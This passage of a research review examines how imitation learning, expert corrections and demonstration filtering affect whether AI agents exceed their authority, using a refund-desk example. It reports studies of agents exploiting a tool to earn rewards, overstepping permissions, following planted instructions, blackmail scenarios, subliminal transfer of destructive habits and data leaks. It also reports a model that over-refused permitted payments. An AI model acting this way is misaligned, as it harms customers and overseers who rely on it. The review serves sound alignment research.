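The student was Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and the teacher was GPT-4o. After initial training on demonstrations, the student succeeded in 65.7% of unfamiliar games. This rose to 91.0% after one round of corrections, fell to 83.6% after the second and reached 91.8% after the third. GPT-4o succeeded in only 65.7% of games when it played without the hidden information. Llama also reached 91.8% when it served as its own teacher with that information, so in this game the information mattered more than a stronger teacher.

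Choudhury and Sodhi then varied how freely the teacher could use what it knew:

| Teacher's use of hidden information | Student's success rate after one round |
|---|---|
| Almost none | 73.1% |
| Moderate | 91.0% |
| Unrestricted | 5.2% |

The unrestricted teacher gave advice such as going straight to stove burner 4 because the kettle was there. The advice was correct, but the student had no way to know where the kettle was. The moderate teacher told the student to look in places where kettles are often found, which the student could do in any kitchen.

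In their theory of this trade-off, the student's average performance is at least the teacher's minus a penalty that grows with the distance between the teacher's actions and the best the student could do with its own information. The penalty is larger when mistakes are hard to recover from.

The same trade-off applies to facts at the refund desk, but authority works differently. Suppose a manager writes "this customer has a good record, so refund her" and the model can look up the record. The model can then follow the advice easily and without hidden information, but the advice still leads it to exceed its authority.

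### One model as teacher and student

Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, make the teacher and student the same model. As the teacher, it receives hints in its prompt, such as the software tools a stronger model used to complete the task. As the student, it receives no hints. They compare two ways to train it:

- **π-Distill** generates attempts with the hints. It rewards successful attempts and trains the model to produce similar ones without the hints. A setting called α determines how much of the training goes to the teacher and how much to the student.
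- **On-policy self-distillation** generates attempts without the hints. It rewards success and penalizes the student when its token probabilities differ from those the model would give with the hints.

Both methods also limit how much the teacher and student can diverge. The table gives success rates for Qwen3-8B on planning trips and on two kinds of simulated customer service. The hints came from a larger DeepSeek model, and the customer service training covered only retail.

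| Training | Trip planning | Retail service | Airline service |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 3.4% | 6.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 23.9% | 6.7% |
| Cloning with full reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 32.3% | 29.1% | 8.0% |
| On-policy self-distillation | 37.5% | 27.3% | 14.0% |
| π-Distill, best α for each test | 44.1% | 31.1% | 12.0% |

π-Distill, which learns from the teacher's attempts, did better on the two tasks it had trained for, so training on the student's own attempts was not always better. The airline test had only 50 tasks and its results varied widely between runs, so it doesn't show which method generalizes better.

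For Qwen3-8B on retail service, on-policy self-distillation worked worst with the most detailed hints, which listed every tool call and its inputs. These hints also produced the largest difference between teacher and student. A related problem appeared in Dai and colleagues' image experiments, which used a similar kind of teacher: the imitators mostly stopped using their zoom tool.

### Letting an expert take over

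In DAgger, the expert labels every step, but an expert can also take over partway through a task and finish it. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this with coding agents in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*. A student model started fixing a software bug, and a stronger model took over at a random point within the first 30 turns. The researchers kept only the attempts that passed the software's tests, and trained the student only on the expert's part. In one example, the student spent 29 turns failing to find the bug before the expert found and fixed it.

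They evaluated the results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Compared with ordinary imitation, the corrections raised the share of problems solved by a relative 14% for a model with 7 billion parameters and 13% for one with 32 billion. The larger model solved 39.0% of the problems after training on an even mixture of 1,922 corrected attempts and full expert attempts. This was 23 more problems than it solved after training on about 2,000 full expert attempts. The researchers found that the mixture worked better than corrections alone.

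Much of the benefit depended on what they left out of training. With the best mixture, the larger model solved 40.0% of the problems. When they also trained it on the student's part of each corrected attempt, it solved 31.8%, barely more than the 31.2% it had started with. When they left in attempts where an agent kept repeating itself, it solved 36.4%. All of these attempts had passed the software tests, so passing didn't guarantee that the behavior in an attempt was worth copying.

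A takeover could also mislead the expert. Lauffer and colleagues didn't tell the expert model that another model had taken the earlier steps. This may do little harm when the task is to fix a bug. But if the student had issued a refund without permission, the expert could mistake the refund for its own action and continue as though someone had authorized it. The company should therefore tell the expert who took each action and what permissions that model had.

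### When the expert makes mistakes

Theory published since DAgger has weakened the case against cloning. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, describe a recent result that the error of a clone trained with the usual loss need not grow with the length of the task. The result requires an expert who makes no mistakes and an imitator that can represent her policy. Their own work studies experts who do make mistakes.

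One analysis considers an expert who follows the ideal policy with probability 1 − η at each step and otherwise acts according to some other pattern, called noise. The imitator's goal is to match the ideal policy. If the imitator has only recordings of the expert, the amount of data it needs in the worst case is roughly proportional to (1 − η)<sup>−H</sup>, where H is the number of steps. With 10% noise, going from 50 steps to 100 multiplies that amount by about 194. If the expert can also label the situations the imitator itself gets into, the amount grows at most with the square of H, so doubling the steps multiplies it by no more than four.

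On-policy training alone was not enough in experiments with NAIL, a method in which the student always takes its most likely action when it generates attempts. Standard on-policy distillation instead samples from the student's probabilities. The experiments trained small models to add 31 numbers in steps, with a teacher that had a 20% chance of introducing an error at each token. NAIL reached perfect accuracy, while cloning and standard on-policy distillation both failed completely.

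The theory applies to the refund desk only when an action the company wants to avoid is a mistake by the expert's own standards, as junior employees' unauthorized refunds are. When nobody knows which actions are noise, the theory requires, among other things, that the ideal action be more common than any particular mistake. Junior employees meet this condition because they escalate 95% of the time. In the pooled transcripts, however, 56% of tickets end in a refund and only 38% in escalation, so the method would treat the refund as the ideal action. A senior employee's refund isn't noise, because she meant to grant it and was right to.

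### Task success and authorization

The experiments on these methods mainly measure whether the model completed its task or how much reward it earned, and they don't report how often it exceeded its authority. Some design choices would also make overreach hard to notice. For example, LEAP's teacher corrects only failed attempts, so a model that succeeded through an unauthorized shortcut would receive no correction.

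Penaloza and colleagues removed the tool that transfers a customer to a human because models consistently exploited it to earn rewards. Their customer service results therefore don't show whether a model would learn to escalate. They do show that simply rewarding escalation could fail in another way, by teaching a model to hand over tickets it should resolve itself.

Lauffer and colleagues provide a rough indication of obedience. They had GPT-5 classify why attempts failed, and one category was not following instructions, which is broader than breaking a limit on authority. Among failed attempts in which the 32-billion-parameter model submitted a fix, this category accounted for 40.8% before the additional training, 22.8% after ordinary cloning on 3,000 full expert attempts, and 24.2% after training on the best mixture with corrections. The corrections helped the model fix more bugs, but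 they didn't reduce this category's share of failures more than ordinary cloning did.

Tu and Tu measured how often their model exceeded its authority, and it did so less often after training on its own attempts. The correction came from a reward rather than an expert's labels. The result makes it plausible that correcting a model on its own actions can reduce overreach when the correction targets overreach directly, but it doesn't show how well an expert's labels would work.

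### The cost of corrections

The expert time needed depends on the task. In the kart test, the program made five steering decisions per second, and labeling 15 laps at normal speed would take about 50 minutes. The Mario test used 5,000 labels in each of 20 rounds, which was practical because a program supplied them. If a manager spent 30 seconds on each of 1,000 refund tickets per round, 20 rounds would take about 167 hours.

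Correcting can also be harder than demonstrating. Choudhury and Sodhi give the example of a student that puts the wrong object in a microwave. The expert has to work out what went wrong and remove the object before she can show how to heat the right one. They suggest that people could instead record the key facts or subgoals of a task, which takes less work than a full demonstration, and leave the detailed corrections to a language model.

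A language model is a cheaper corrector, but it needs information about the limits of the student's authority. The models in AuthorizationBench sometimes exceeded their own authority, so a company using one as a corrector would have to check the model's labels for actions that exceed the student's authority before training on them.

On-policy training also requires the company to run a model that still makes mistakes. If the customers are real, some will receive unauthorized refunds during training. The payment software could hold each refund until the manager has labeled it, but customers would have to wait. The company could use simulated customers instead, but the model would learn from situations that real customers might not create.

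For a simple limit, the company may not need an expert. A short program can label every request above $100 "escalate", and the payment software can enforce the same rule. A manager is more useful for cases that a rule doesn't settle, such as whether a colleague's "fine by me" counts as approval.

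## Can demonstrations that relied on authority be filtered out?

Instead of correcting a model on its own actions, a company can edit the transcripts before training, so that the model doesn't learn to copy actions it has no permission to take. The procedure has three steps:

1. The company writes down what the model may do, before anyone reads the transcripts.
2. A person or a program marks every recorded action that goes beyond this list.
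3. The company drops the transcripts that contain marked actions, excludes the marked actions from the training loss, rewrites them, or replaces them with asking or escalating.

Researchers have tested dropping, excluding and rewriting, but mostly on records that language models produced and mostly to remove poor or harmful work. There is much less evidence about replacing an action with an escalation.

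### Setting the limits in advance

Reviewers should set the limits on what the imitator may do before they read a demonstration, because reading how well a senior employee handled a refund may incline them to let it through. *MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) sets such limits for labeling the actions of agents that operate phones. The user's request determines what the agent may do, and information the agent finds later can fill in missing details but can't authorize anything new. If a user asks the agent to add a hotel's address to tomorrow's calendar entry, the agent may take the address from the booking confirmation. If the confirmation also contains an instruction to forward the itinerary to a stranger, following it is still a violation. The label goes on the action that commits the violation, not on the steps leading up to it.

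At the refund desk, the company's list of permitted actions takes the place of the user's request. Suppose the list lets the model look up orders, correct delivery addresses, refund up to $100 and pass larger requests to a supervisor. An order record can show how much a customer paid, but it can't raise the $100 limit. Looking up the order before a large refund doesn't need to be marked, because the model should do that before passing the request to a supervisor.

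The list should also cover things the model can't do, and tianpan.co suggests including promises it can't keep, tools it doesn't have and shorthand that only works between colleagues. Ordinary data cleaning, such as removing personal details and duplicates, leaves all of these in place. Finding them means reading the transcripts sentence by sentence, which costs more than most companies spend on cleaning.

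### Four ways to treat one transcript

Suppose a customer asks for a $140 refund. A senior employee looks up the order, corrects the customer's delivery address, issues the refund, tells him to expect the money within five days and promises to phone him on Friday. The refund is above the model's limit, and the model can't make phone calls, so the company marks the refund and the promise to be filtered out. It should also mark the message about the five days, which is only true if someone has issued the refund.

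| Treatment | What the model trains on | What it learns to do about the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the transcript | Nothing | Nothing |
| Exclude the marked steps from the loss | The order lookup and the address correction | Nothing |
| Rewrite the marked steps | The lookup, the correction and a message that a supervisor has to decide | Explain the limit |
| Replace the refund with an escalation | The lookup, the correction and the handover to a supervisor | Pass the request on |

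Excluding a step from the loss is called masking. Each step gets a weight m, which is 0 for a marked step and 1 for any other, and its loss becomes −m log π(a|x). The model still reads the masked steps when it learns to predict later ones, which preserves the context but also leaves the refund as a clue about who was writing. If the employee then waived a late fee and nobody marked the waiver, the model would learn that waivers tend to follow refunds. The company therefore has to mark every action that needed more authority than the model has, not just the first.

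Rewriting can produce a message that promises a supervisor's decision when no step notifies the supervisor, so the customer will wait for a decision that won't come. Replacing the refund with a real handover avoids this, but the original record doesn't show what the supervisor would have decided. The company can end the transcript at the handover or ask a supervisor to supply the decision.

It could also keep the refund in the data under a role label, so that the model learns whose behavior it was.

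### How much can a filter miss?

The marking has to be thorough, as the refund desk example illustrates. Authorized staff granted refunds on 54% of all tickets. If the company drops those tickets, 46% remain: 2% where junior staff issued refunds without permission, 6% declines and 38% escalations. The clone's refund rate is then 2/46, or 4.3%. If the filter misses one in ten of the authorized refunds, another 5.4% of the original tickets stay in the data and the clone's refund rate rises to 7.4/51.4, or 14.4%.

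| Treatment of refunds by authorized staff | Refund | Decline | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them all | 56% | 6% | 38% |
| Drop them all | 4.3% | 13.0% | 82.6% |
| Drop nine in ten | 14.4% | 11.7% | 73.9% |
| Replace them all with escalations | 2% | 6% | 92% |
| Replace nine in ten with escalations | 7.4% | 6% | 86.6% |

Here, masking gives the same figures as dropping because the table counts only one action per ticket. A refund that the filter misses does about twice as much damage after dropping as after replacement, because dropping leaves fewer tickets to outweigh it.

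These treatments target only the refunds that authorized staff issued, so they leave in the junior employees' mistakes and the declines. But the model has no permission to approve or decline large requests. If the company instead marks every action that exceeds the model's own limits, no matter who took it, the only responses to large requests that remain are escalations, and the clone escalates every time.

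If senior staff had written every ticket, with their usual 90% refunds and 10% declines, filtering out the refunds would leave only declines. The clone would then turn away every customer, including those who deserved the money. If the filter missed one refund in ten, the clone would grant 47% of requests. It would never escalate in either case. Filtering removes refunds but doesn't supply the escalations that should replace them, so someone has to write those.

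Dropping the refund tickets also skews the remaining data, because every ticket left that a senior employee signed ends in a refusal. A model running through a senior employee's account could therefore learn to refuse, even though no individual ticket in the filtered data is misleading.

### A test of filtering by permission

*Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) filtered an agent's runs in simulated banking, travel and office work by whether its actions were permitted. The text the agent read contained planted instructions, such as to send money to a stranger. Yu wrote a one-page policy for each area, and a program compiled from the policy checked every action. The program refused a payment if the user had never named the recipient and the account had no history with them.

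The agent, Qwen3-8B, generated its own training runs. Yu compared several ways of using them and tested the results on new user tasks:

| Training | Runs with a forbidden action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2% | 35.5% |
| Copy successful runs | 30.8% | 35.4% |
| Copy successful runs with no forbidden action | 28.8% | 40.2% |
| Then prefer those runs to failures with no forbidden action | 31.9% | 41.0% |
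| Then prefer those runs to runs with a forbidden action | 10.3% | 39.9% |

The last two rows use preference training, which takes two runs of the same task and trains the model to make one more likely and the other, rejected run less likely. In the last row, the rejected run stops right after the forbidden action.

In Yu's test, filtering by permission reduced forbidden actions by only 2 percentage points more than keeping every successful run did, a difference no larger than the variation between training runs. The filter had little to remove, because only 71 of the 570 successful runs contained a forbidden action. At the refund desk, more than half of the tickets contain one, so a filter could have a larger effect there.

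The much larger effect in the last row came from using forbidden actions as examples of what not to do. A company could use its marked refunds the same way, but the model may learn to avoid an action even when it has permission. In one training run, permitted payments fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 runs. The model also stopped creating calendar events in the travel tasks, and its success rate on travel tasks that required changes fell from 64.3% to zero.

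Yu concludes that the training data must include cases where the policy permits a restricted action and cases where it doesn't. Even that may not be enough, since the data included 25 permitted calendar events. The refund company should at least keep tickets with refunds below $100, so that the model doesn't learn to treat all refunds as forbidden.

The rules also contained mistakes. In 26 of the 71 flagged successes, the program had flagged something the user had asked for. Yu recommends replaying existing runs through the program before training, to check that it doesn't reject requested actions. The company could do the same with tickets a supervisor has already confirmed to be within the model's limits.

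This experiment filtered a model's own runs, and planted instructions caused many of the violations. No one with greater authority had demonstrated the forbidden actions. The experiment therefore shows how selection by permission can work, but not how much it would reduce overreach learned from senior employees.

### Does filtering discard skill?

Senior employees' transcripts may contain the company's best examples of finding the right order, recognizing an unusual problem and calming an angry customer. Dropping every transcript with a large refund would remove 90% of the large requests these employees handled, along with most of that skill. Masking is a reasonable alternative because it removes only the refund from the training loss and keeps the skilled steps around it.

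Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, tested this on software bugs. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on another model's attempts, 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed. Claude 4 Sonnet judged each step of the failed attempts, and the researchers masked the steps it judged harmful.

| Training data | Test problems solved |
|---|---|
| All attempts, no masking | 28.5% |
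| Successful attempts only | 30.9% |
| All attempts, harmful steps masked in the failures | 32.2% |
| All attempts, harmful steps masked throughout | 29.4% |

Masking the failures worked better than dropping them, so the failed attempts contained skill worth keeping. The 1.3-percentage-point difference is small, but the researchers' analysis suggests it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The last row of the table shows that also masking steps in the successful attempts removed most of the benefit. In a check against 444 steps that people had labeled, about 40% of the steps the judge marked as harmful were not harmful, so useful work may have been masked. This matters for the refund desk because the transcripts that need masking are often the successful ones. A rule about amounts should make fewer such mistakes than a judgment about quality, but filtering out promises and other loose wording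 would require judgment.

The judge also found only 28% of the harmful steps. Masking the steps it found still helped in the coding test. For permissions, such a low detection rate would be a serious problem, because a filter that caught 28% of the authorized refunds would lower the clone's refund rate only from 56% to 48%.

Developers already mask individual steps of demonstrations in larger systems. *Iris* (AllSpark Team, 2026) trains web-search agents on another model's successful runs. A judge marks poor turns, such as redundant searches or calls to tools that don't exist, and the team masks them so that the agent reads them without learning to produce them. To avoid discarding legitimate exploration, the team masks at most 10% of the agent's turns in any run. Masking is one part of a long training process, so the agents' strong final scores don't show how much it contributed.

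The 10% limit makes sense for masking low-quality replies, but not for masking actions the model has no permission to take. In a transcript with 20 replies, the company could mask only two. If the employee had issued a refund, waived a fee and extended a warranty in separate replies, and the model wasn't permitted to do any of these, it would still be trained on one of them.

Filtering transcripts by quality can also select different ones than filtering by permission. In *ClawTrack*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) score each step of an agent's run on whether it pursues the right goal, avoids wasted effort, uses the available information and checks its results. They trained three models on 5,000 successful runs, chosen either at random or by highest score. They then measured how many tasks each model passed at least once in three attempts. The smallest model scored 34 with random runs and 44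 with the highest-scoring ones, and the largest scored 67 and 86, respectively.

Part of this gain follows from the design, because a model needed a minimum process score to pass and was trained on runs selected by the same kind of score. But a separate score for the result also rose, from 0.326 to 0.410 for the smallest model and from 0.551 to 0.637 for the largest. Training on well-executed runs therefore seems to improve more than the qualities used to select them.

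None of the four process criteria covers whether the agent had permission. A senior employee who reads the order carefully, refunds the right amount and confirms the payment would score well on all of them. If the company selected transcripts this way, it could end up with more large refunds in its training data than before. The company would have to check permission first, then select for quality among the remaining transcripts.

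### Rewriting and keeping examples of stopping

Masking leaves a gap where the model most needs guidance. Filling it requires new text, and Anthropic's experience suggests that the quality of that text matters a lot.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, used fictional situations that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of similar situations, using a judge to keep only those in which the assistant resisted. This lowered the misconduct rate from 22% to 15%. They then generated new responses with extra instructions encouraging the assistant to discuss its ethical reasons, and removed those instructions before training. The best version lowered the rate to about 3%.

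A second dataset contained conversations in which users asked for advice about ethical dilemmas. In the last step of producing it, Claude was given the relevant part of Anthropic's written principles and rewrote each response. When the researchers left out this step, the trained model's rate of misconduct rose from about 1% to 19%.

In the first comparison, the assistant behaved well in both datasets, so removing bad behavior was not enough to get the best result. The refund company could follow this example by giving its rewriter the list of limits and asking for a reply that explains them. The reply might say that the order appears to qualify, that refunds above $100 need a supervisor's decision, and that a supervisor now has the ticket. The evidence for this approach is indirect, because Kutasov and colleagues measured serious misconduct rather than routine overreach, and their original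 transcripts came from a model.

Some developers deliberately preserve examples of stopping. *EvoCUA* (2026), which describes an agent that operates a computer, uses a judge to mask redundant steps in training runs. For impossible tasks, it removes all the intermediate actions but keeps the agent's reasoning and final report of failure, so the training data shows when to give up. A refund company should remove less, because a supervisor needs the facts that the model gathered before escalating. A model trained only on the final handover might stop looking up orders.

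### What can remain after filtering?

The refund calculations assume that the unwanted behavior is confined to the marked actions, so that removing those actions removes it. Two experiments with artificial data give reason to doubt this.

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher model to delete files and accounts even when it could archive or suspend them instead. The teacher then wrote plans for harmless tasks, such as listing files. The researchers dropped every plan that contained a word related to deletion and trained a student model on the rest. On ambiguous tasks, the student chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model. In a simulation that carried out the actions, 33.9% of the student's attempts destroyed something, compared with 6.4% for the original.

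Part of the first result came from the short format of the teacher's plans, which taught students to commit to an action immediately. A student that learned the same format from a teacher without the deletion habit chose destruction 6.9% of the time. The results ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across three training runs. When the prompt explicitly prohibited destruction, the students mostly complied.

The filter may have passed on some information. It removed between 39% and 84% of the teacher's plans in the three main runs, so the remaining tasks were not a representative sample. A reviewer could approve each remaining plan and still miss a pattern across the collection, such as the senior employees' tickets all ending in declines. This can't be the full explanation, because the habit also passed to larger students when the filter kept most of the data. Dang and colleagues suggest that training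 on a teacher's output may make the student's parameters more like the teacher's. That mechanism would not apply in the same way to human demonstrators, who have no such parameters.

Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, studied the effect of removing only the harmful steps from an agent's runs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 1,000 runs in which an agent forced its way past an obstacle, for example by shutting down another program. Gemini removed the harmful steps for a second version, and wrote runs that were harmless from the start for a third. Dixit trained Llama 3.3 70B on each version and sampled 1,000 responses per model to measure how often each leaked confidential information in a fictional company.

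| Training data | Responses that leaked information |
|---|---|
| No additional training | 4.6% |
| ToolACE, a public collection of tool use | 7.3% |
| Harmless from the start, written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| Harmless from the start, written by Gemini | 15.5% |
| Adversarial, with the harmful actions removed | 24.6% |
| Adversarial | 24.9% |

Removing the harmful actions made almost no difference. Dixit calls this "phantom transfer" and argues that the adversarial instructions affected the whole run, perhaps through the choice and order of tools. Training on runs that Gemini wrote as harmless from the start led to fewer leaks, but the rate was still more than three times the original, so some of the increase came from training on generated runs even when they were harmless.

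The filter may also have contributed. Gemini was instructed to remove any step in which the agent checked its own permissions, along with the harmful actions, so the filtered runs would show an agent going ahead without checking. The experiment can't show whether this mattered, because it had no version that kept the checks. A company filtering for authority should keep these checks, since checking permission is part of what it wants the model to learn.

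The experiment was also limited to one trained model, synthetic data and a single test prompt for each main scenario. The filter deleted steps outright, so the results are weak evidence of how well masking or rewriting would work. The experiment also had no human demonstrators. Gemini had instructions to make the agent overcome obstacles by force, whereas a senior employee who grants a refund is doing her job properly. Her transcript may contain no comparable trace for a filter to detect.

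A ticket could still contain traces of the demonstrator's position after a filter removes her refund. She may settle questions quickly, state facts without giving a source and rarely suggest that anyone else needs to agree. A model could learn from this manner to act without asking. The lower rate for runs that were harmless from the start gives the company some reason to prefer tickets that staff handled under the model's limits over tickets it edited afterwards.
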